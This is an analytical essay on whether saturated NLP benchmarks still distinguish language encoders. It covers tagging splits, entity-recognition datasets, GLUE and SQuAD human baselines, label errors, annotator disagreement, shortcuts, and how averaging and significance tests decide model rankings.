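The standard test for English part-of-speech tagging consists of *Wall Street Journal* articles from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated text. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) retrained six taggers published between 2000 and 2018. Their accuracies ranged from 96.46% for the oldest, TnT, to 97.74% for the newest, Flair, a gain of 1.28 points in nearly two decades.

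In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), Christopher Manning examined a sample of the Stanford tagger's errors to find out why progress had slowed. He attributed 28% of them to inconsistent reference tags or the lack of a clear rule, 15.5% to wrong reference tags, and 12% to words whose correct tag was unclear even in context. He judged that a tagger could plausibly learn to get another 16% right. Most of the rest required difficult linguistic distinctions or involved words missing from the training data.

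More than half of the errors therefore involved the labels. Gorman and Bedrick measured the Stanford tagger's accuracy at 97.35%. If its errors there follow the same proportions, a tagger that corrected all the errors unrelated to labels would reach about 98.5%. A tagger could score higher by matching inconsistent labels by luck. Choosing the correct tag whenever any of their six taggers found it would give 98.9%.

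Sentence accuracy, the share of sentences tagged without any error, is easier to interpret than word accuracy and shows larger differences, but it doesn't separate these taggers more reliably. TnT scored 47.7% and Flair 61.1%, a margin of 13.4 points. The test set has 129,654 words but only 5,462 sentences, so the standard error grows by a larger factor than the margin does, from about 0.07 points for words to 0.9 for sentences when the scores are treated as independent.

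Accuracy on words that never occur in the training data ranged from 85.9% to 92.9%. This measure is more useful than overall accuracy to someone whose texts contain many unfamiliar words. Gorman and Bedrick found that the taggers disagreed most on headlines, where capital letters make ordinary nouns look like names, so a small difference in overall accuracy may partly reflect how well a tagger handles headlines.

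### Standard, random and adversarial splits

The standard Penn Treebank test set consists of fixed sections of the corpus, and Gorman and Bedrick suspected that some published gains were specific to those sections. Using McNemar's test on the standard split, they found a significant difference between every pair of the six taggers they compared. They then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits, each with 80% of the sentences for training and 10% for testing, and applied a Bonferroni correction.

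Most of the ranking held up, but the Stanford tagger's lead over another tagger, LAPOS, did not. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger led by 0.13 points, or about 170 words. It was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits, and worse on two. On OntoNotes, a version of much of the same text relabelled by a single annotator, it was never significantly better and was worse on 14 of the 20. Correcting for 20 tests makes significance harder to reach, which explains some of the failures, but not the splits where the Stanford tagger scored lower.

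In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied that random splits are too easy. Dividing a corpus at random puts sentences from the same article into both training and test data, so the model has already seen much of the test vocabulary. Gorman and Bedrick had themselves noticed that "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training article and once in the test set of the standard split, whereas a random split would spread them more evenly.

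Søgaard and colleagues compared several alternatives. One puts the longest sentences in the test set. Another, an adversarial split, picks a random sentence and uses its nearest neighbours as the test set, so that the test sentences resemble one another and differ from the training data. They also tested on new text from a similar source, which for tagging meant articles from the news agency Xinhua. They report the share of a random baseline's errors that the tagger avoids:

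$$r = \frac{p_s - p_b}{1 - p_b}$$

where $p_s$ is the tagger's accuracy and $p_b$ the baseline's. The result was 0.962 on random splits, 0.960 on long sentences, 0.944 on adversarial splits and 0.927 on the Xinhua articles. The remaining error was nearly twice as large on the new articles as on random splits.

Random splits and the Xinhua articles gave opposite results for one part of the tagger, an output layer that scores whole sequences of tags instead of treating each word separately. Removing this layer lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the Xinhua articles, a significant improvement. A team that tested only on random splits would have kept the layer, even though it made the tagger slightly worse on new text.

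The new articles may differ in their labels as well as their language, and Søgaard and colleagues acknowledge that differences between annotators could explain the tagging result. *How Bad are PoS Tagger in Cross-Corpora Settings?* (Wisniewski and Yvon, 2019) raises the same problem for Universal Dependencies, where training and test sets sometimes follow different annotation practices. A low score on a new corpus may therefore reflect tagging errors or a difference in annotation rules.

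Adversarial splits don't solve this problem, and their difficulty depends on how they are constructed. *Splytters* (2026) is a software library with 31 ways of splitting data. In its demonstration on artificial data, the same classifier scores 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial ones. Such splits are more useful for comparing models on the same split than for predicting accuracy in practice.

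Szymański and Gorman (2020) combined repeated splits of two datasets to estimate the probability that one tagger is better than another, or that the two are practically equivalent. A tie is therefore a possible finding, but the estimate applies only to text like that in the two datasets. Søgaard and colleagues recommend collecting several independent test sets where possible.

### Finer entity types

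Another response to saturation is to use harder labels. For UltraBERT, Park and colleagues used two newer entity datasets, which they describe as more challenging and therefore better at separating models. Few-NERD has 66 entity types and 37,648 test sentences. The English part of MultiCoNER v2 has 33 types and consists of short sentences in lower case. They fine-tuned all the encoders themselves, using the same search over settings for each:

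| Encoder | Few-NERD, base | Few-NERD, larger | MultiCoNER v2, base | MultiCoNER v2, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.6 | 67.8 | 53.8 | 57.7 |
| RoBERTa | 67.1 | 68.1 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| MosaicBERT | 65.7 | – | 57.8 | – |
| NomicBERT | 66.9 | – | 60.1 | – |
| GTE-en-MLM | 66.4 | 67.1 | 59.2 | 63.0 |
| ModernBERT | 66.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 | 60.9 |
| Ettin | 66.5 | 67.8 | 57.4 | 62.3 |
| UltraBERT | 67.4 | 68.3 | 57.9 | 63.5 |

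Few-NERD barely separates these encoders, although their scores appear to leave plenty of room for improvement. At base size, UltraBERT scores only 0.8 points higher than BERT, which is eight years older, while the same two models are 12.9 points apart on SQuAD 2.0. The lowest Few-NERD score, MosaicBERT's 65.7, is only 1.7 points below the highest, and the larger BERT from 2018 beats the larger ModernBERT.

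The test set is large enough to keep sampling error small. Even if each test sentence contained only one name and two models disagreed on 15% of the names, the standard error of a margin would be about 0.2 points. UltraBERT's small lead over BERT is therefore probably not due to sampling error. Most neighbours in the ranking are separated by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

The narrow range could mean that inconsistent labels limit every model to a similar score. Finer entity types create more borderline cases, but there are many even with the four types in CoNLL-2003. Rücker and Akbik had to decide whether an airport is an organisation or a location, and whether "Florida Supreme Court" is one name or two. The scores could also be close because the distinctions require knowledge that none of these encoders has. Judging 100 errors by hand from each of two or three encoders,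 as Rücker and Akbik did for FLERT, would help to distinguish these explanations.

On MultiCoNER v2, the base-size encoders' scores span 6.3 points, and NomicBERT leads UltraBERT by 2.2. The test set has 249,980 sentences, so sampling error can't plausibly account for a gap of that size. The metric may contribute to the spread. Park and colleagues report macro-F1 on this benchmark, which averages the F1 scores of the entity types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one. If an encoder has an F1 of 90 on a type with 900 names and 30 on a type with 100, its macro-F1 is 60, while pooling the names would give about 84. A few rare types with unreliable labels can therefore change the score noticeably.

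Letter case may also help explain NomicBERT's lead. NomicBERT, GTE-en-MLM and MosaicBERT, three of the four highest scorers at base size, use a vocabulary without capital letters, so they learned names in lowercase, as they appear in MultiCoNER v2. Park and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the dataset measures a real difference between encoders, but that difference matters more for search queries than for edited news.

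The encoders also rank differently on the two datasets. Across the eight base-size models, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores is close to zero. Among the nine larger models that Park and colleagues tested, it is about 0.5. A team could therefore change an encoder's standing in "named-entity recognition" by choosing one dataset over the other.

Training on fewer examples can separate encoders even without finer entity types. In Znotins's Latvian comparison, 14 encoders trained for entity recognition on 1,024 examples scored between 72.4 and 83.6, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.6 to 2.2 points. Some of the encoders were pretrained on little Latvian text, so part of the range reflects exposure to the language. The difference is worth measuring for someone who has to label Latvian text with a small annotation budget.

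## What classification, question-answering and similarity scores can still distinguish

Encoders overtook the published human scores on SQuAD 1.1 in 2018 and on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 in 2019. The leading models now score within a point of one another on most GLUE tasks. Scores can be this close because some labels are wrong, annotators really disagree, the data contains shortcuts, or the models have mastered the task. A small further gain means something different in each case.

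### From launch to scores above the human baselines

When Wang and colleagues launched GLUE in 2018, the best system averaged 70.0. BERT reached 80.5 that October, and by 24 May 2019 a version of BERT trained on several tasks at once had scored 83.9. That month, *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) estimated human performance at 87.1. RoBERTa scored 88.5 two months later.

When SQuAD 1.1 appeared in 2016, its baseline model had an F1 of 51. In October 2018 an ensemble of BERT models scored 93.2, above the official human score of 91.2. On SQuAD 2.0, released in June 2018, the first systems scored about 66 and people scored 89.5. RoBERTa passed that human score in July 2019 with 89.8.

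Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) report in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that by 2023 the human baseline ranked 23rd on the GLUE leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD 2.0. The best systems outscored people by 8.3 points of exact match on SQuAD 1.1 and 4.1 on SQuAD 2.0.

### What the human scores measure

Nangia and Bowman hired crowd workers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and excluded anyone who got fewer than 65% of these right. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test examples per task (145 for WNLI). The human prediction was their majority answer, or their average rating for STS-B. The human score of 87.1 therefore combines the answers of five people with little training, and Nangia and Bowman call it a conservative estimate. Their workers scored 66.4 on CoLA, while linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored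 71.3.

The workers also had little chance to learn each dataset's conventions. On QQP, the workers scored an F1 of 59.5 and BERT scored 72.1. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write instructions that matched QQP's labels, but BERT could learn the conventions from some 364,000 examples. When they trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, its F1 dropped to 55.8, below the workers' score.

The human baselines for SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 were calculated differently. For version 1.1, at least three crowd workers answered each question, and one answer served as the human prediction while the others served as references. For version 2.0, the human prediction was the majority choice among about five answers. Practice also makes a large difference. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues answered about 1,000 SQuAD 1.1 questions after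 500 practice questions each. Their F1 was 95.1, almost four points above the official human score and equal to that of XLNet, the best model they tested.

Declerck and colleagues argue that such baselines can't support claims of "superhuman" performance. They object that people and models answer different sets of examples, that the human score is computed differently across tasks, that low pay may have discouraged careful work, and that some reference labels are wrong. The first objection is the weakest, because using a random sample of 500 examples makes the human score less precise but doesn't bias it. On RTE, where people scored 93.6, the standard error is 1.1 points. The other objections mostly suggest that the baselines are too low. Declerck and colleagues add that the evidence doesn't show that people are better than the models either.

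### Where scores stand in 2026

The table compares human scores with those of BERT-large and the 380-million-parameter UltraBERT. The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores among UltraBERT and the Ettin and ModernBERT models of similar size, all as listed by Park and colleagues. MRPC and QQP scores are accuracies, and STS-B scores are Pearson correlations.

| Task | BERT-large, 2018 (test) | People, 2019 (test) | UltraBERT, 2026 (development) | Gap among three leading encoders |
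|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 60.5 | 66.4 | 71.2 | 0.2 |
| SST-2 | 94.9 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 0.7 |
| MRPC | 85.4 | 80.8 | 93.4 | 1.9 |
| STS-B | 87.6 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 0.7 |
| QQP | 89.3 | 80.4 | 92.6 | 0.4 |
| MNLI matched | 86.7 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 0.5 |
| QNLI | 92.7 | 91.2 | 95.4 | 0.2 |
| RTE | 70.1 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 1.8 |

UltraBERT's average is 4.1 points above the human average, but three quarters of that lead comes from MRPC and QQP, the two paraphrase tasks. People still score higher on SST-2 and MNLI. The comparison also favours UltraBERT, because its scores come from the development sets used for tuning.

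Of the six tasks scored by accuracy, only QQP has a gap among the three encoders larger than the minimum detectable effect, and that gap is 0.4 points. SQuAD 2.0 separates the encoders better, at least at base size, where UltraBERT has an F1 of 89.2, Ettin 87.4 and ModernBERT 86.7. Among the larger models, the scores are 90.9, 90.4 and 89.8.

### Wrong labels

If 3% of a test set's labels are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores 97%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten datasets, three of which were text. They trained a classifier on each dataset and flagged the examples where it confidently preferred a different label. Five crowd workers then judged each flagged example or, for the largest datasets, each one in a random sample. A label counted as wrong if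 fewer than three workers supported it.

By this definition, 2.9% of the labels are wrong in IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews sorted into positive and negative. The rate is 3.9% for Amazon product reviews and 1.1% for 20 Newsgroups, a topic-sorting task. These are minimum estimates, because nobody checked the examples that the classifier didn't flag.

However, many of these labels are disputed rather than clearly wrong. Of the 725 errors in IMDB, a majority of workers chose the opposite label in only 173, or 0.7% of the dataset. In the other 552, no answer had a majority, so they belong with the disagreements discussed below.

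Northcutt and colleagues tested how label errors affect model rankings only for images. Correcting the labels left the order of the models unchanged. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and gave the right answer less often. If text encoders behave the same way, part of a larger encoder's lead could come from reproducing label errors.

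Some datasets have much higher error rates. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) attributes rates above 20% more to faulty annotation guidelines than to careless annotators, and reports that models score much higher on corrected labels. Labels can even contradict each other within one question. Declerck and colleagues found a SuperGLUE reading question about what changes an object's motion in which "mass of the object" is labelled correct and "the object's mass" incorrect.

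### Disagreement among annotators

In MNLI, each official label is the majority choice of five annotators. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected 100 new labels for each of the 1,599 matched development examples on which only three of the five had agreed. The new majority differed from the official label in 31.8% of these examples, or about 5% of the whole development set.

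They did the same for SNLI, an older dataset of the same kind. One SNLI text describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. Three of the original five said yes, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that she may or may not be, so the official label reflects an unrepresentative sample of opinion. In another example, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the claim is that the person "is falling to safety". The new annotators split 50 to 50, so no single label can be right.

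Five annotators are too few to settle close cases. If 60% of readers would choose one label and 40% another, the majority of five annotators will pick the less popular label 32% of the time. Even a model that used the best strategy, always giving the more popular label, would score only 68% on such examples.

A model that always gave the answer preferred by the 100 annotators would score at most about 95 on MNLI's official labels. The best encoders in the table score 91.3, so official labels that differ from the annotators' preferred answer could account for more than half of their errors. Nie and colleagues also found that the models of 2020 were almost always right where annotators agreed strongly, but barely better than guessing where annotators agreed least.

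Some disagreement still comes from mistakes. To measure how much, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues had four annotators relabel 500 of these MNLI examples and explain each label (*VariErr NLI*, 2024). At least a month later, the annotators judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotators who chose it rejected every explanation they had given for it. Counting each distinct label once per example, the annotators had assigned 878 labels, of which 749 remained, an average of 1.5 per example. So about 15% of the labels were mistakes, and much of the disagreement remained without them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same two rounds of judgements to separate the difficulty of an example from lasting differences between annotators.

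Leaving out disputed examples can change a comparison. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the GLUE examples on which all five workers agreed, the human lead over BERT grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points. Part of this increase comes from the selection itself, because they chose the examples using the same human answers they then scored. Comparing two encoders on these examples wouldn't have that problem.

### Shortcuts

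Crowd workers wrote the second sentence in each MNLI pair. For each text, they had to write one sentence that follows from it, one that might be true and one that contradicts it. Many contradicted the text by adding "no", "never" or "nothing", so a model can guess the label from the wording.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier that saw only the second sentence. It got 53.9% right on the matched test set, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common label, even though the task should be close to impossible without the first sentence. They then split the test set into an easy part, which this classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part.

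This gap overstates how much the models rely on shortcuts, because the hard part consists of examples where the usual cues mislead. Gururangan and colleagues also point out that some cues are legitimate. For example, "animal" often appears in sentences that follow from the text because a text about a dog is also about an animal.

These models were also much weaker than current encoders. If the easy examples make up 53.9% of the data and an encoder with 91.3% overall accuracy gets them all right, it must still get at least 81% of the hard examples right. This shortcut therefore can't explain most of what encoders have gained since 2018. But because of the shortcut, an MNLI score of 54 isn't evidence that a model can compare two sentences, so the useful range of scores is narrower than it looks.

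Other shortcuts depend on both sentences, so a test on the second sentence alone can't reveal them. Declerck and colleagues cite studies in which BERT's accuracy fell to chance or below on examples built so that the usual cues gave the wrong answer. A rising average can also hide specific weaknesses. *SuperGLUE* (2019) compares GLUE systems on a diagnostic set that Wang and colleagues built around chosen linguistic phenomena. The systems had improved on double negation, but sentences with "or" remained very difficult.

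### New questions for SQuAD

High scores can also be genuine. The best way to check is to write new questions by the original procedure, as Miller and colleagues did for SQuAD 1.1. They took articles from the same list of Wikipedia pages, using versions from around June 2016, and gave crowd workers nearly the same instructions. They made three more test sets the same way from *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Each of the four sets has between 7,900 and 10,100 questions. They ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on these sets without retraining them.

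The table gives F1 scores, with a model's rank among all those tested in brackets for the four leading models.

| | Original test set | New Wikipedia | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 95.1 (1) | 92.3 (1) | 81.7 (5) |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 (2) | 92.2 (4) | 85.7 (2) |
| Tuned BERT-large | 93.3 (6) | 91.0 (7) | 82.5 (4) |
| BERT-large baseline | 92.7 (8) | 90.8 (9) | 80.8 (8) |
| BiDAF + ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
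| Miller and colleagues themselves | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |

XLNet again matched trained people on new Wikipedia questions. Both scored 2.7 points lower than on the original questions, so the new ones were probably a little harder. This is good evidence that the best models had mastered this kind of question on Wikipedia text.

As with CoNLL-2003, there was little sign that years of competition had produced models suited only to the old test set. Scores on the two sets had an almost perfectly linear relationship, with each additional point on the original set corresponding to 0.92 points on the new one. Scores on the public development set also matched those on the hidden test set, except for three models whose developers had trained them on the development questions. This suggests that development scores on large sets are reliable, but it provides little evidence about sets as small as RTE's.

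The ranking was less reliable for models with similar scores. The straight line covers models almost 20 points apart, and the top models' scores on the new Wikipedia set have 95% intervals of about 0.5 points either way. The set is precise enough to show that BERT beats BiDAF, but not to rank XLNet and XLNet-123, which are 0.1 points apart.

On text from other sources, the average model lost 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. People lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. Models that scored higher on the original SQuAD set still tended to score higher on the new text, and a one-point lead on the original set corresponded to a 1.36-point lead on Amazon reviews. But XLNet fell from first to fifth on Amazon reviews, four points behind XLNet-123, which it had narrowly beaten on the original set. A small lead on SQuAD therefore doesn't reliably show which model is better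 for product reviews.

Miller and colleagues couldn't explain the drops in score by answer type, sentence structure or the reasoning the questions require. Training on more datasets helped only some models. The best of these, Delphi, scored higher on Reddit and Amazon than every model trained only on SQuAD, but still well below people.

### What 0.3 points mean on STS-B

In STS-B, a model rates how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. A pair gets 0 if the sentences are unrelated, 1 if they only share a topic, and 2 if they share some details. It gets 3 if they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, 4 if they differ only in unimportant details, and 5 if they mean the same thing. Several people rated each pair, and the reference score is the average of their ratings.

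A gain of 0.3 points means a rise in the correlation from, say, 0.928 to 0.931. If the model's outputs are rescaled to fit the ratings as well as possible, the typical size of its errors is

$$s_y\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $s_y$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. With $s_y = 1.5$, the error falls from 0.56 to 0.55 points on the five-point scale. Hardly any user would notice.

A gain of 0.3 points on STS-B could also easily be due to chance. The development set has 1,500 pairs, so the standard error of a single correlation, roughly $(1-r^2)/\sqrt{n}$, is 0.36 points here. The standard error of the difference between two models whose outputs correlate at 0.96 is about 0.25 points.

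The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation can matter more than the gain being measured. BERT-large scored 87.6 by Pearson and 86.5 by Spearman on the test set, but 95.8 and 82.3 on the pairs where Nangia and Bowman's workers all agreed. People probably agree most on pairs at the two ends of the scale. A model that separates these two groups gets a high Pearson correlation even if it orders the pairs within each group badly, whereas Spearman depends on the order of all the pairs. Spearman is the better measure for ranking search results. Pearson is better for checking whether the distances between scores match people's judgements, which matters if a program adds or averages the scores.

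Models can probably still improve on STS-B. The average human ratings that Nangia and Bowman collected correlated with the reference ratings at 0.927. If both sets of ratings are equally noisy and their errors are independent, a model that predicted the true average opinion would correlate with the reference at $\sqrt{0.927} \approx 0.963$. UltraBERT's score of 93.4 (a correlation of 0.934) is above the human score but about three points below this limit.

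### Flat scores and worn-out tests

A plateau in scores doesn't necessarily mean that a test can no longer distinguish between models, though researchers often conclude that it does. Park and colleagues showed this by training encoders with 150 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 8.8 trillion tokens, over four times as many as ModernBERT was trained on, and testing them at intervals. GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 scores stopped rising after 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Scores on BEIR, a collection of search datasets, didn't improve significantly after the first test at 275 billion tokens, while the models kept getting better at predicting hidden tokens in both the training text and held-out text.

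This result contradicts an expectation in *NeoBERT* (2025). Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that encoders could train on at least as many tokens as decoders without levelling off, citing a 1-billion-parameter decoder that showed no signs of saturation after training on 9 trillion tokens.

Park and colleagues conclude that encoders have an upper limit that more pretraining text can't raise. Their best evidence is that larger models scored higher on the same tests. With 15% of tokens hidden in pretraining, the GLUE average was 88.9 for the encoder with 150 million parameters, 90.2 for the one with 380 million and 91.8 for the one with 1.3 billion. The small encoders had therefore levelled off below GLUE's maximum score. Training the 380-million-parameter model to imitate the largest one raised its score to 90.8, so a model of that size could also do better.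 BEIR scores levelled off earliest, at less than half of the maximum of 100.

They also compared their largest encoder with SmolLM2, a decoder with 1.7 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. After further training on questions in this format, later versions of the decoder did better than earlier ones, while the encoder's scores levelled off. These tests clearly left room for higher scores. But the models differ in size and training data as well as design, so this one comparison can't show that all encoders have such a limit.

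Alternatively, the later encoders may have improved in ways that these tests don't measure. The gains in predicting hidden tokens may come from rare words or facts that GLUE seldom requires. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples could also even out small differences between pretrained models. A flat curve rules out only gains larger than its noise, which is a few tenths of a point for a GLUE average.

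The evidence from larger models is also weaker for individual tasks than for the average. Park and colleagues' two finished UltraBERT models differ by 1.5 points on GLUE. Half of this difference comes from CoLA, where the larger model leads by 6.0 points, but CoLA scores are unusually sensitive to the pretraining method. Another quarter comes from RTE, where the 2.9-point lead amounts to eight examples. MNLI still separates the two sizes, by 1.3 points on 9,815 examples. On SST-2 the larger model leads by 0.1 points, and on MRPC it trails by 0.2. A task can therefore be useful for comparing some models but no longer for others, and the GLUE average includes both tasks that are still useful for a given comparison and tasks that are not.

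The largest encoder's scores also levelled off, and this is the hardest case to interpret because Park and colleagues had no bigger encoder to show that higher scores were possible. Running its early and late versions on Miller and colleagues' Amazon questions would help to explain the plateau, because people scored far above the models there. If the late version did better, the flat curves on GLUE and SQuAD would reflect a limit of the tests. If it did no better, the case for a limit in the encoder would be stronger.

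## How scores on many tasks are combined into one verdict

Most encoder papers base their claim that a model is better on a macro-average, which gives every task the same weight. An example from a small task therefore counts for far more than one from a large task. A few tasks with large differences between models can also decide the result.

### What one example is worth

When scores are averaged over $T$ accuracy tasks, one more correct answer on a task with $n$ examples raises the average by $100/(Tn)$ points. With the usual eight GLUE tasks, this is 0.045 points on the RTE development set and 0.0003 on the QQP development set. A model can therefore gain a 0.3-point lead with seven more correct answers on RTE, but would need about 970 on QQP.

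CoLA has extra influence because of its metric. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the sentences is acceptable, and a model with error rate $e$ makes equally many errors of both kinds. Its Matthews correlation is then

$$\text{MCC} = 1 - \frac{e}{2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi = 0.7$, each point of accuracy corresponds to 2.4 points of Matthews correlation. Classifying one more CoLA sentence correctly therefore raises the average by almost 0.03 points, about twice as much as one more SST-2 example, even though CoLA has the larger development set.

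The small tasks also supply most of the sampling error. The tasks have separate examples, so their errors are independent, and the standard error of a lead in the average is

$$SE_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{T}\sqrt{\sum_t SE_t^2}$$

where $SE_t$ is the paired standard error on task $t$. For two recent base-size encoders, it comes to about 0.4 points, using Card and colleagues' agreement regression for the accuracy tasks and the conversion above for CoLA. CoLA, RTE and MRPC account for more than 90% of the variance. A lead of 0.3 points is less than one standard error, before counting any variation between seeds.

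Weighting each task by its number of examples would cut the standard error of the combined score to about 0.1 points. But two thirds of the examples come from QQP, so the score would mostly reflect performance on that task.

### Two tasks behind a 2.5-point lead

EdgeCoder-31M, the English ModernELECTRA encoder, averages 86.0 on GLUE, and the Ettin model with 32 million parameters averages 83.5. The table gives the scores Shtopko and colleagues list for these two and for MiniLM-L12, an older encoder with 33 million parameters. The EdgeCoder scores come from a sweep with a single seed.

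| Task | EdgeCoder | Ettin | MiniLM | EdgeCoder's lead over Ettin | EdgeCoder's lead over MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 64.9 | 57.4 | 59.1 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| SST-2 | 92.2 | 92.0 | 93.3 | 0.2 | −1.1 |
| MRPC | 91.8 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| STS-B | 90.2 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| QQP | 91.1 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 83.4 | 85.6 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| QNLI | 90.3 | 90.7 | 91.9 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
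| RTE | 82.7 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Mean | 86.0 | 83.5 | 84.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

EdgeCoder's leads over Ettin on the eight tasks add up to 19.3 points, or 2.4 per task (subtracting the rounded averages gives 2.5). CoLA and RTE account for 15.5 of those points, about four fifths. On the other six tasks, EdgeCoder leads by an average of 0.6 points. Its 8-point lead on RTE amounts to 22 examples. Its 7.5-point lead on CoLA corresponds to about 3 points of accuracy, so if GLUE scored CoLA by accuracy, the overall lead would shrink to 1.9 points.

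The lead over Ettin is still too large to be sampling error. The standard error of the lead is about 0.5 points, slightly more than for the base-size models because weaker models disagree more often. EdgeCoder would very probably lead again on new examples of the same eight tasks. But someone classifying film reviews or matching duplicate questions should expect almost no benefit.

EdgeCoder's average is 1.4 points higher than MiniLM's, yet MiniLM does better on SST-2, QQP, MNLI and QNLI, the four tasks with the most training data. Weighting each task by the size of its development set would put MiniLM ahead by 0.4 points.

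### One category behind TabiBERT's lead

*TabiBERT* introduces TabiBench, a benchmark of 27 Turkish datasets in eight categories. Within each category, datasets with larger test sets count for more, and the overall score is the unweighted mean of the eight category scores. TabiBERT scores 77.28, which is 1.62 points higher than BERTurk's 75.66.

| Category | TabiBERT | BERTurk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
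| Question answering | 69.71 | 60.16 | 9.55 |
| Code retrieval | 56.95 | 54.54 | 2.41 |
| Academic texts | 70.06 | 69.00 | 1.06 |
| Information retrieval | 75.44 | 74.84 | 0.60 |
| Natural language inference | 84.51 | 84.33 | 0.18 |
| Text classification | 83.44 | 83.42 | 0.02 |
| Token classification | 93.42 | 93.67 | −0.25 |
| Semantic similarity | 84.74 | 85.33 | −0.59 |

Question answering supplies about three quarters of the total. Without it, TabiBERT would lead by 0.5 points over the other seven categories.

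The gain in question answering comes mostly from one dataset, TQuAD, which has 2,520 of the category's 2,699 test questions. TabiBERT leads there by 9.0 points, about 2 of which come from reading longer passages. The other dataset, XQuAD, has only 833 training examples, and its results look unstable, with BERTurk scoring 16, TabiBERT 33 and the multilingual mmBERT 70.

All these scores come from a single fine-tuning seed. The TabiBERT team repeated some of the closest comparisons with five seeds, but not question answering, which accounts for most of the lead. Most of the lead is therefore based on one run per model and dataset. A gap of 9 points on 2,520 questions is still far larger than the usual variation between seeds, so the choice of seed is unlikely to explain it unless BERTurk's run partly failed.

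*TabiBERT* acknowledges this pattern. It describes the four short-text categories (the last four in the table) as close to saturation, and calls margins below one point "indicative rather than established". By that standard, at most three of TabiBERT's six category leads over BERTurk are established.

The weighting of datasets within a category can also change which model leads. In text classification, one set of product reviews makes up 94% of the test examples, and the two models are 0.02 points apart on it. BERTurk is 7.8 points better at classifying tweets about news, but that dataset has only 150 test examples and hardly affects the category score. If the four datasets in this category counted equally, BERTurk would lead by 1.8 points instead of trailing by 0.02.

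mmBERT's lead of 1.70 points over TabiBERT is just as concentrated. Two thirds of it comes from code retrieval, and a single dataset of translated programming problems supplies 44%.

In all these cases, scores on saturated tasks are so close that they barely affect the difference between two averages. Tasks with low or widely spread scores therefore decide the ranking, even though all tasks are weighted equally. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) mentions the geometric mean as a way to stop tasks with more room for improvement from dominating. For EdgeCoder and Ettin, however, using it raises the share of the lead that comes from CoLA and RTE from 80% to 84%, because a geometric mean depends on ratios and a gain of 7.5 points is proportionally larger at 57 than at 90.

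### Counting wins instead of points

Counting how many tasks each model wins is a simple way to limit the influence of any one task. If two models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any given task, and the sign test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. The two-sided p-value is $2/2^8 = 0.008$ for winning 8 of 8 tasks, 0.07 for 7 of 8, and 0.73 for 5 of 8. With eight tasks, a model therefore has to win all of them for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

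The sign test ignores the size of the differences. For comparing two classifiers on several datasets, Janez Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test in his 2006 guidelines. This test partly accounts for size by ranking the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adding up the ranks of the wins and losses separately. EdgeCoder's only loss to Ettin, by 0.4 points on QNLI, is the third-smallest of the eight differences, so the losses have a rank sum of 3 out of 36. Of the 256 ways to assign signs to eight ranks, 5 give the losses a sum of 3 or less, so the two-sided p-value is $2 \cdot 5/256 \approx 0.04$.

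The methods disagree on the comparisons above:

| Comparison | Mean lead | Median lead | Wins–losses | Sign test p | Wilcoxon p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeCoder over Ettin, 8 tasks | 2.4 | 0.9 | 7–1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| EdgeCoder over MiniLM, 8 tasks | 1.4 | 0.1 | 4–4 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| TabiBERT over BERTurk, 8 categories | 1.6 | 0.4 | 6–2 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| TabiBERT over BERTurk, 27 datasets | 1.1 | 0.6 | 15–12 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

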